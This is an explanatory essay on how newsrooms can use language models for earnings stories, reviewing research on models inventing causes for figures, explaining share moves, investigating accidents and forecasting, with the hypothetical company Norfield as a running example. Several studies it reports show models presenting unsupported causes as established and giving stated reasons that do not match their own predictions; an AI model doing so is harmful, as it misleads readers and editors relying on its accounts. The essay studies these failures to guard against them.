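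An experiment can go further and estimate how much a price cut changed revenue. Suppose Norfield had cut its prices in 50 sales regions, chosen at random, and kept them the same in 50 others. The weather and the competition would affect both groups about equally, so the unchanged regions would show roughly what would have happened without the cut. The difference in revenue between the groups would be the estimate, and code could calculate its margin of error.

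Quarterly results rarely come with evidence like this. The argument applies to records of totals, so a newsroom has to decide whether each data source contains only totals.

### When background knowledge is enough

Requiring a causal claim to be true in every possible sequence of events consistent with the data may seem too strict. For example, when airlines lost most of their passengers in April 2020, reporters didn't need a data field to identify the pandemic as the cause.

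The definition of support allows for this because it counts background knowledge along with the record. But knowledge about lockdowns and closed borders establishes the cause of the airlines' losses, and that knowledge has its own evidence, which an editor can inspect. Tying the story to the passenger figures does not confirm the cause.

No such event is known in Norfield's case. A model's background knowledge covers only what usually makes a company's revenue fall. That is a good guide to what a reporter should ask, but it can't justify stating why one particular company's revenue fell. Even if somebody had counted the causes of a thousand similar falls, the count might at most justify calling a cause probable.

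Philosophers call this kind of reasoning, from an effect back to a likely cause, abduction. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. It argues that developers train language models to write text that people find compelling, which favours lovely explanations. The cautious customers are a lovely explanation because they would account for the fall in revenue, the thinner margin and the weak share price, but a lost contract would also account for all three.

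### Why did the student sleep badly?

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models write when data show that something changed but not why. It used data from three studies of American college students, selecting 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's recent average. Three small models explained each day under six conditions, producing 14,922 explanations.

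The conditions combined three amounts of evidence with two prompts. The smallest set covered activity, sleep and mood over three days. The next added signals such as phone use and conversations, and the largest also included location or the academic calendar. Both prompts asked what may have contributed to the unusual day. The "open" prompt added only mild reminders, such as to flag weak evidence. The "bounded" prompt told the model to propose only causes it could trace to the data, to point out missing data, and to hedge where the evidence was thin.

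The researchers were looking for overreach, which means claiming more than the evidence supports, even where nothing said is known to be false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, for example whether it named an unsupported cause. The score is the share of questions that got a "yes". These are the averages with the open prompt, followed by the bounded one:

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
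|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

A score of 0.214 is about 3.4 faults per explanation, and 0.080 is about 1.3. The bounded prompt removed around 60% of GPT-5-nano's overreach but only 6% to 18% of Qwen's. It increased Llama's overreach in three of nine combinations of dataset and evidence. The largest of these increases was 67%, but the score rose only from 0.016 to 0.026, or about a sixth of a fault per explanation.

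Unsupported causes were the most common kind of overreach. With the open prompt, 30% to 39% of the questions about causes got a "yes", depending on the dataset. The models almost never put events in the wrong order. They usually described the unusual day correctly, then added stress, tiredness or social withdrawal to explain it.

More evidence did not reliably help. On average, open-prompt scores stayed flat in StudentLife and fell in the other two datasets, but the models differed. GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher with the most evidence than with the least in all three datasets, rising from 0.211 to 0.223 in StudentLife. The falls came from Qwen and especially from Llama, whose score dropped from 0.123 to 0.016 in GLOBEM. Zhu and colleagues think the risk is greatest when the evidence is rich enough to suggest a plausible story but too weak to establish it. For example, a deadline near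 a bad night suggests stress but doesn't show that the student felt any. If they are right, adding the fall in Norfield's shares to the prompt could make an invented cause more likely.

Hedging did not solve the problem either. On one day a student had slept nearly 14 hours and hardly moved. Llama's output with the bounded prompt included a statement that the reason could not be conclusively determined, but it still offered interpretations and got a "yes" on 5 of the 16 questions. In another case, the record listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day and labelled it poor sleep, presumably because of a processing error. GPT-5-nano's output described the value as unusual, then gave possible explanations.

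These scores need some caution. Both prompts asked for an explanation, so the models were partly following instructions. Two of the researchers scored 100 explanations themselves and agreed 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach, but they don't report how often they agreed with the LLM judge. Personal data also differ from company results, but a newsroom that asks a model why revenue fell is making much the same request for an explanation.

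### How often models pick the right cause

Nobody knows why those students slept badly, so Zhu and colleagues could not check whether the models' explanations were correct. Klymenko's experiment on industrial sensors used simulated faults, so the explanations could be checked against the true causes. Each of the 260 incidents began with an unexpected reading from a tank or a heated vessel, caused by a real change in the process, a faulty instrument, or data corrupted on the way to the operator.

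Conventional detection software identified the right cause in 90.0% of the incidents. Klymenko then gave four open models the software's evidence, without its conclusion, and asked them to choose the cause. In a second test, the models received only the sensor readings.

| Model | Correct from the evidence | Correct from the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 51.5% | 37.7% |
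| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 59.2% | 38.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 46.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 52.3% | 41.2% |

The models did worst on corrupted data, which they recognised in 20 to 57 of 100 cases, while the detectors recognised it in all 100. Even when the evidence mentioned, for example, five missing or impossible values, a typical sign of corruption, the models tended to give a faulty instrument as the cause. When they had only the readings, Llama gave that answer for 258 of the 260 incidents and the smaller Qwen for 259, so in effect their answer did not depend on the data.

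The detectors' success shows that the right background knowledge can determine a cause. Klymenko had built into them how noisy each sensor was and how fast a reading could plausibly change. The models had only a summary of this, so the comparison slightly favours the detectors. Klymenko designed both the detectors and the simulated faults, and did not test any leading model.

Finding the relevant evidence is often easier than working out the cause from it. *EviRCA* (2026) describes a system for locating the source of faults in large software services. Among its failures on single faults, the system had missed the faulty component in only 22.5%. In 35%, it had the right evidence but chose a downstream component with a stronger anomaly. A model could make the same mistake with Norfield by building its explanation around the 34.4% fall in profit, the most dramatic figure in the record, when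 the trouble began with revenue.

A model can also go wrong when both the event and its supposed cause are verified facts. In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) took 3,008 questions from school materials, each pairing an assertion with a reason, and asked 21 open models whether the reason explained the assertion. In one pair, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and the reason is that the medulla controls sneezing. Both are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

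When both statements were true, the best models reached a Matthews correlation of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Very small models rejected nearly every explanation, while larger ones accepted too many false ones. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, accepted 85% of the real explanations and 36% of the false ones. In the Qwen3 family, increasing model size from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised acceptance of real explanations from 80% to 85% and of false ones from 24% to 31%, but the correlation did not change.

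Liu and colleagues conclude that models mistake similarity of meaning for causation, but their evidence is thin. The false explanations that one model accepted were only slightly closer in meaning to the assertions they were supposed to explain than those it rejected (0.571 against 0.547, with a standard deviation of about 0.08). A quarter of the questions were about mathematics, where a reason is a proof rather than a cause. The error rates matter more to a newsroom than the explanation for them, since a model might wrongly join "Norfield changed its chief executive" and "Norfield's revenue fell" with "because" even if both statements pass every factual check.

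*Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification* (Yuan, Zhang and Ma, 2025) also found more errors in reasoning than in facts, this time in finance. Three very small models rated applicants for credit and explained their decisions. Between 16% and 32% of the explanations contained a factual error, and between 52% and 82% contained faulty logic, such as giving an applicant's weakness as a reason for a good rating.

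### Why the shares fell

Business stories often explain why a share price moved. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, measured how much of such moves can be explained. They had models read company announcements, including transcripts of calls with investors, and estimate how the market would react. They ran the test live, so no model could have seen the outcome in training. The test covered three frontier models and nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025, according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*.

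The usual explanation for a share-price move around an earnings announcement is the earnings surprise, the gap between a company's profit per share and what analysts had forecast. The researchers estimate that standard methods based on this gap account for about 8% of the variation in these moves. Models that read the transcripts accounted for 11% to 16%. The best systems, which also generated rules for their own use from their past mistakes, accounted for close to 20%.

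One rule the software learned was to assume that the share price already reflects good news. According to Koijen and Levy's slides, a company with record profits and 20% growth has usually only met expectations. The same reasoning applies to bad news. If investors had feared a 12% fall in Norfield's revenue, a fall of 8.0% could have lifted the shares. Norfield's record contains no analysts' forecasts, so there is little evidence for "the shares fell because revenue fell" beyond the order of events.

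The 80% figure measures how well estimates match the size of share-price moves across many companies. Nobody checked the causes themselves, so it doesn't show that 80% of explanations for those moves are false. A rule can also predict a move without identifying its cause. But a leading model with the full transcript leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained, so a model with Norfield's short table should not name the reason for a 6% fall.

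Judging the news itself is also hard. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) compared 14 AI agents with professional analysts on whether company news was new, whether it mattered and whether it was good or bad. The best agent matched the analysts on all three in 52.4% of cases. The events were invented and all concerned suppliers to the chip industry, and other analysts might have disagreed with some of the judgements.

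### Stronger models and unsolved accidents

Most of the models in these experiments were small. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) tested stronger ones on real investigations into accidents and vehicle defects, many of which had officially ended with no cause determined. A model received a question and some initial evidence, and could request more over up to 15 turns. It then had to either close the case with a cause or leave it open and say what was missing. Of the 64 cases in the main test, 41 had no official cause.

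Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the cases, as judged by GPT-6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol also found that 91% of Gemini's answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, put the figure at 55%, so the exact rate is uncertain. Gemini treated the cause as settled in all 23 cases that had an official cause and in 17 of the 41 that did not.

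One of those 17 concerned a small plane that hit trees after take-off. A test after the accident found low pressure in one cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were missing. Investigators concluded that the engine had lost some power for unknown reasons. Gemini closed the case even though it wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined.

GPT-6 Sol did better when it investigated the same cases itself. It closed 78% of those with an official cause and left 85% of the others open, and Sonnet 5 found overstatement in only 5% of its answers. These results suggest that a strong model need not overstate its evidence, but Bi and colleagues treat them only as a reference because GPT-6 Sol had also written their training examples.

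The accuracy figures are less informative than they look, because the agency alone often predicted whether a case ended with a cause. A rule based only on the agency would have scored 83.0%, averaged over cases with and without a cause, compared with 79.3% for Gemini and 81.8% for GPT-6 Sol. The researchers therefore removed the evidence on which the conclusion rested from 23 cases. Gemini still reached a conclusion in 93% of them, compared with 100% when they removed the same number of other items.

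A newsroom can run a similar test on Norfield by changing the 6% fall in the shares to a 6% rise, leaving the rest of the record unchanged, and asking the model for an explanation again. If the model explains the rise just as readily, perhaps by citing the company's steady forecast, its first explanation depended on little in the record.

Training can make a model more careful. Bi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 545 worked investigations, and the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%. The trained model left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open, but it reached a conclusion in only 44.9% of the cases where it should have. When the training examples included no unsolved cases, the model never left a case open. News archives presumably contain few stories in which the cause is reported as unknown, which may be one reason models rarely write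 them.

None of these experiments tested news written from company results, and research on causes in news writing is scarce. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) cites 2024 work by Carro and colleagues on headlines that present a correlation as a cause. We therefore don't know how often today's leading models would invent a cause when writing about Norfield, and a newsroom would have to measure this itself.

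### What to write instead

A newsroom has four main alternatives to letting the model infer a cause:

| Approach | What the Norfield story could say | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Report a stated cause | Ruth Calder blamed weak demand. | Whether Calder is right |
| Decide the cause by a separate method | Norfield sold 10.7% fewer tools, at higher prices. | Why customers bought fewer |
| List rival causes | Norfield may have lost a contract or cut its prices. | Whether the real cause is on the list |
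| Say that the cause is unknown | Norfield gave no reason for the fall. | The cause |

Like any other statement, a stated cause has to keep its speaker, and it also needs a field for what it explains:

```
stated cause: weak demand
explains: fall in third-quarter revenue
source: Ruth Calder, chief executive
document: results statement, 29 October 2026
```

The "explains" field lets code stop the model from using weak demand to explain the fall in the share price. A sentence that names Calder as the source is as reliable as a quotation, so the explanation itself could still be wrong. Executives have a reason to blame weak demand rather than admit that they lost their biggest customer. An editor who suspects this can add an analyst's explanation to the record in the same form and have the story report both.

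A separate method can decide the cause and put it in the record before the model writes. Klymenko also tested this arrangement, with detectors choosing the cause and models explaining it in two or three sentences. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed the mechanical rules, including the number rule, and the other four failed only because of a missing bracket. Klymenko, the only rater, checked 50 of the accepted explanations and found 46 faithful to the evidence. Eight of the ten from the smallest model were of little use because they only restated what the cause meant.

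The detectors had chosen the wrong cause in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the error. Letting a model overrule the detectors would not have helped, because even the most accurate model would have corrected only 9 of those 26 decisions and made 89 of the 234 correct ones wrong.

For Norfield, the separate method could be a calculation that splits the change in revenue between the number of tools sold and their price. With *Q* for the number of tools, *P* for the average price, and 0 and 1 for last year and this year, the change is

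$$(Q_1 - Q_0)P_0 + (P_1 - P_0)Q_1.$$

Suppose Norfield's accounts show that it sold 4.48 million tools at $100 last year and 4.00 million at $103 this year. Selling fewer tools reduced revenue by $48.0m and higher prices added $12.0m, which accounts for the fall of $36.0m. These figures rule out a price cut, but they do not show whether the hardware chain left because of the higher prices or for some other reason.

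Explanations for share price moves need statistical tests. Tancrez (2026), in *When Correlations Break*, describes a system in which a language model reads news and company filings and proposes which events moved which prices. Tests then check, for example, whether the price moved unusually after the event. Of 190 proposed links, 127 passed. Tancrez, whose company sells a product that uses this method, warns that a false explanation can still pass if it fits the data by chance. Such a test might show that Norfield's shares fell unusually far on the day after the results, but not whether investors disliked the revenue or the forecast.

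Asking another language model to judge the cause is a weaker check. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to score, from 0 to 100, whether a news article caused a price change in a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome of events. Under the prompt, an article that is only related in topic should get a low score. The models in CLEAR-3K did poorly on a similar distinction.

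Listing rival causes at least keeps a model from settling on one too early. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models diagnose software faults, counts it as an error when a model names a definite cause without first considering at least two reasonable alternatives. An early mistake is likely to persist, since models in *AbductionBench* (Salimi, 2026) rarely revised their first hypothesis when new evidence arrived.

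But readers may assume that the first cause on a list is the most likely. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible causes of faults in heavy vehicles, and cautions that the ranking does not show how probable each cause is. In one incident, the system put the right cause third because it ranked causes higher when several of its AI analysts had found them independently. A list drawn from general knowledge would also fit almost any company with falling revenue. It is more useful to the reporter, who can turn it into questions for Norfield, than to readers.

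The remaining option is to say that the cause is unknown. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) requires a cautious answer to state that the evidence is insufficient, name the obstacle, such as a missing comparison group, and propose how to find out more. A news story needs only the first of these. Code can print "Norfield gave no reason for the fall" whenever an editor has marked the stated cause as "none given", so the model doesn't have to fill in a "why" section.

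In routine earnings stories, a newsroom should report the cause the company states, or say that the company gave none. Calculations such as the split between price and volume are worth adding where the data allow them. The newsroom should leave inferred causes to a reporter, who can phone Norfield and ask about the hardware chain.

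## Predicting what will happen next

A reporter can phone Norfield and ask why revenue fell. Nobody there knows for certain what revenue will be next quarter, though readers want to know that too. A story can address the question in three ways:

| Kind of statement | Example | What an editor can check on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Reported forecast | Norfield expects revenue of $400m to $420m next quarter. | That the company made this forecast |
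| Trend extended by a formula | If revenue falls at the same rate for another year, it will be $378.9m in the third quarter of 2027. | The arithmetic |
| The model's own prediction | Norfield's revenue will recover next quarter. | Nothing |

The second example multiplies this quarter's revenue by the ratio of the last two third quarters (412.0 × 412.0 / 448.0). An editor can check the calculation but not the assumption behind it, and other assumptions are just as easy to apply. If revenue fell by the same amount again, rather than the same percentage, it would be $376.0m. Or suppose second-quarter revenue was $396.0m. If revenue keeps growing at the same percentage rate as it has since then, it will reach $428.6m next quarter, above the top of the company's own forecast. A story that extends a trend therefore has to make clear which trend it uses and what period the trend covers.

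Some predictions are hard to spot. "A temporary dip" predicts a recovery, and "the first of several weak quarters" predicts more weak quarters. Code can search a draft for "will", "likely" and "set to" and hold any sentence that uses one of them without a forecast field in the data to support it, but it would miss both of these phrases.

The record can support the first two kinds of statement, but a model's own prediction needs evidence of how the model's earlier predictions turned out.

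### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that Norfield's revenue next quarter will exceed $410m, the midpoint of the company's forecast. Revenue of $405m wouldn't prove the model's prediction wrong, because it included a 30% chance that revenue would not exceed $410m. Judging the model's reliability requires comparing many of its predictions with the actual results.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of 100 forecasts at 70%, about 70 should come true. If only 75 of 100 forecasts at 90% come true, the forecaster is overconfident at that level.

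A forecaster needs more than good calibration. Suppose Norfield's revenue beat the midpoint of the company's forecast in 14 of its last 20 quarters, a frequency of 70%, called the base rate. Someone who gave a 70% chance of beating the midpoint every quarter would be well calibrated as long as the rate held, but could not tell a good quarter from a bad one.

The Brier score measures both qualities. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is

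$$(p - o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if revenue exceeds $410m (0.3²) and 0.49 if it does not (0.7²). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Exaggerating does not pay. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the average score is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q),$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 70%, saying 70% scores 0.21 on average and saying 100% scores 0.30.

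For Norfield, the score to beat is 0.21, which anyone can get by repeating the base rate. But Norfield reports only four times a year, and even over 100 forecasts at 70%, luck typically moves the average score by about 0.02 either way. A newsroom could collect 100 forecasts in one quarter by covering 100 companies, though a single recession might make many of those forecasts wrong together.

### How well AI systems forecast now

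Two organisations regularly compare AI systems with very good human forecasters on questions that nobody can answer yet. One is the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. Its president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who gave the name "superforecasters" to people with unusually good forecasting records. Software generates half of the benchmark's questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

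ForecastBench reports an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. That fits the formula 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average Brier score. These are the scores that Harford (2026) gives in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, a column from October:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
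| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |

AI models quickly closed the gap with superforecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best model by 0.020 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

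The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the latest systems have answered none of the same questions, so the scores depend on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both points are fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

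The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by recruiting ten professional forecasters each season to answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots. It compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means, for example, that the bots said 57% where the professionals said 70%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages so far:

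| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the two 2026 seasons is small enough that it could be due to chance, though four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus competition. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

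The best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters on questions that mostly settle within months, and neither side is clearly ahead on either benchmark. But these systems are specialised. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. *FutureEval spring results* reports that the best bot Metaculus built from a single model, a short prompt and a news search came 18th of 173. A model that writes earnings stories is closer to that bot than to Cassi's system.

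### Following the market

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question. That price is already a good forecast, so a system can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received.

Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 in *The Copier Line*. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 had scored worse than the prices they were given, and none had reliably beaten those prices after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no advantage would pass a 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the prices.

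The *Financial Times* found much the same with interest rates. In a test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system forecast US Federal Reserve decisions as well as the market did, but no better. According to its explanation for one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Where a market price exists, a newsroom could simply report the price and name the market. There is probably no such market for Norfield's revenue, and a system that performs well by following prices may do worse without them.

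### When the model has seen the answer

Live tests are slow because testers must wait for the outcome. Asking a model about past events, which developers call backtesting, is quicker. But the outcome may be in the model's training data or on a web page it retrieves, a problem known as leakage. For example, a model released in mid-2026 could "predict" a company's 2024 revenue by recalling it.

Telling models to pretend not to know an outcome does not solve this problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites an experiment with this instruction that found a 52% gap in Brier scores, presumably between those models and ones that really didn't know. Search tools can also leak the outcome when an article written after the event has the wrong date and gets through a filter.

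The review also describes a paper that reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for a model on 177 past questions, slightly better than a human crowd's 0.0952. The model scored 0.0999 before the researchers corrected its calibration, and they did not correct the crowd's. An informal retest on other questions did not reproduce the result, and leakage is a plausible reason.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested directly whether models had memorised well-known datasets, such as measurements of iris flowers from three species. They put all the examples of two species in the prompt and asked for the species of the flowers from the third. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot name the third species, so it should score zero, as eight standard statistical methods did. Claude Opus 4.6 identified almost all the flowers correctly, so it must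 have memorised the dataset.

In a live test, the outcome cannot leak because it is not yet known. Metaculus also guards against copying. In its spring tournament, bots had an hour and a half to answer each question and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

### What data and news add

Recent information can make forecasts much more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing web search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. But in the spring, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups, including no search, and most of the differences in their results could have been noise. The effect probably depends on the model and on whether the news contains anything relevant to the question.

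Calculating base rates may improve forecasts. In a survey of bot makers after an autumn 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. But the best bots also differed in other ways, including how much their makers spent on each question.

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested how organised data affects forecasts about companies. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked four AI services which of 35 leading Spanish shares would beat the market. One prompt was a plain question. A second prescribed twelve measures, such as price relative to earnings, and a weight for each. In a third version, a person also corrected the model's mistakes. The researchers then calculated the return from buying the five highest-rated shares and betting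 against the five lowest.

| Method | Average monthly return above the market | Correct on beating the market |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Prescribed measures | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Prescribed measures and human correction | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The returns look impressive but cover only ten months. The share of correct predictions barely changed, and human correction lowered it slightly. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, who work for Spain's securities regulator, also report that adding companies' official filings improved accuracy.

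The mistakes they list are a good reason to prepare the record first. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for the travel-technology firm Amadeus IT Group. Another combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price. Models also treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although it was a good sign under the prescribed method.

News can mislead even when it is accurate and early. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and bet on whether American shares would rise or fall. They were right 51.5% of the time, and 16% of them lost everything. The same news can push prices either way. A strong jobs report may raise share prices when inflation is falling but lower them when investors fear higher interest rates.

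### Predictions that fit and reasons that do not

Adding fields to the record can also make a model's predictions worse. In their main experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of examples with known categories and asked it to categorize new rows without tools or code. They then changed the number of columns by mathematically mixing the original values, which preserves most of the information.

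The researchers compared nine methods, and only the language model became less accurate as they added columns. By about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common answer. Yet when the researchers hid the answer in one of up to 60 columns, the model found and copied it with hardly any errors, so the problem was not in reading the table. A model that copies every Norfield figure correctly may therefore still predict the next one poorly.

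On 20 simple tasks with two columns, the researchers also asked the model for the rule it had used to make its predictions, and they drew the pattern that each rule implied.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Predictions and stated rule both fit the data | 6 |
| Predictions fit, stated rule does not | 4 |
| Neither fits | 10 |

The explanation was wrong in four of the ten tasks where the predictions were good. If a model forecasts higher revenue for Norfield "because customers are returning" and revenue rises, the result supports the forecast but not the explanation. A newsroom that publishes a model's forecast should leave out the explanation unless separate evidence supports it.

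These experiments mostly test one model working without code. An AI agent could instead run a standard statistical method, which would be the sensible choice for numerical forecasts. Garnelo's company also develops models specifically for tables, and these compete with general language models for this work.

### Six models, one headline

A forecast can also depend on which model a newsroom uses. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave six leading models 133,867 headlines about American companies from 2023 and 2024. For each headline, the models classified the likely effect on the share price over the next day, week and month as good, bad or unknown. They also gave a score from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive) and a short reason.

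The average standard deviation between the models' scores was 8.4 points for the next day, 14.6 for the next week and 8.3 for the next month. For comparison, scores of 50, 50 and 75 have a standard deviation of 14.4.

One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. Several models judged whether this was good or bad news for the next day and for the next month, and gave a plausible reason for each answer. For the next day, four answered "good" and two answered "bad". For the next month, the two that had answered "bad" switched to "good", one of the others switched to "bad", and three answered "unknown".

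Cheng and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects systematic differences in causal reasoning. Among the most disputed headlines, two models gave more similar causes when their verdicts matched (0.39 on a measure of similarity in meaning) than when their verdicts differed (0.30). But the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so the models may have written reasons to fit verdicts they had already given.

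The models' average score helped predict the next day's share price, but the effect was small. An average score one standard deviation higher went with a return 0.13% higher. The price reflected most or all of this information by the end of that day, so a forecast based on a headline would be of little use to someone who read the story the next morning.

A newsroom can run several models to see when a forecast depends on the choice of model. Agreement among them is weaker evidence, since models learn from much of the same text. Adding more forecasts doesn't always help. In Metaculus's summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far behind the ten best.

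### Should news include model forecasts?

News is already full of forecasts, and hardly anyone checks them afterwards. Harford recounts that when Tetlock collected experts' political and economic predictions, the experts did barely better than chance. The best argument for publishing model forecasts is that a newsroom can score all of them. Readers could also compare an independent probability with a company's own forecast.

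Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to forecasting. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The makers of the top 15 bots in the autumn 2025 survey spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, one forecast for each of AP's 3,000 earnings stories would cost $4,200 a quarter. Alexander also expects ordinary models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026, though they were well behind in Harford's figures from October.

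Some of the enthusiasm rests on weaker evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, also from 2026, Alexander repeats a company founder's claim that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. Such reports may give too favorable a picture of these systems, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it.

One objection is that the benchmarks include some company figures, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, but nobody has published a comparable test on the revenue of hundreds of small companies. Forecasters can also be consistently wrong about a subject. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One miss at 5% could be bad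 luck, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

A published forecast can also affect what it predicts. If a large news agency gave Norfield a 70% chance of missing its target, investors might sell their shares and suppliers might demand earlier payment. Harford worries more broadly about accurate forecasts coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control, and points out that people learn from working through a forecast themselves.

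These objections are strong enough to keep a model's own predictions out of routine earnings stories. A separate, clearly labelled forecasting feature is easier to justify, provided its forecasts beat the base rate in a live test before anyone publishes them.

### Forms that work

For most stories, an attributed forecast is enough. If the record also stores the company's earlier forecasts and results, code can check a sentence such as "Revenue has exceeded the midpoint of Norfield's forecast in 14 of the past 20 quarters." Readers can use that history to judge how far to trust the company, and the article makes no prediction of its own.

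If a newsroom publishes probabilities, it should store each one before the outcome is known, in a form that leaves no room for argument later:

```
question: Will Norfield Tools report revenue above $410.0m
          for the fourth quarter of 2026?
probability: 70%
date of forecast: 30 October 2026
forecaster: model name, version and method
settled by: the company's first results statement for the quarter
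outcome: open
```

The word "first" matters because companies sometimes revise their figures. The newsroom should then publish every result, including the misses, next to the score from always predicting the base rate. A new model needs a new record, because the old model's scores are weak evidence of the new one's accuracy. Early results should also be treated with caution. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind systems ranked above superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by April as more questions settled.

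Code should also check each forecast for simple mistakes. Bot makers told Metaculus that their systems sometimes treated an open question as already settled and gave a nearly certain answer. A wrong forecast at 99% scores 0.98, so one such mistake can cancel out many good forecasts. Some makers therefore set upper and lower limits on the probabilities.

Conditional statements are safe when they only involve arithmetic. "If revenue is at the low end of the company's forecast, it will be 2.9% lower than this quarter" follows from the record (400 / 412.0). "If Norfield cuts its prices, revenue will rise" is a prediction, even though it has the same grammar. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems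 still trailed the best superforecasters.

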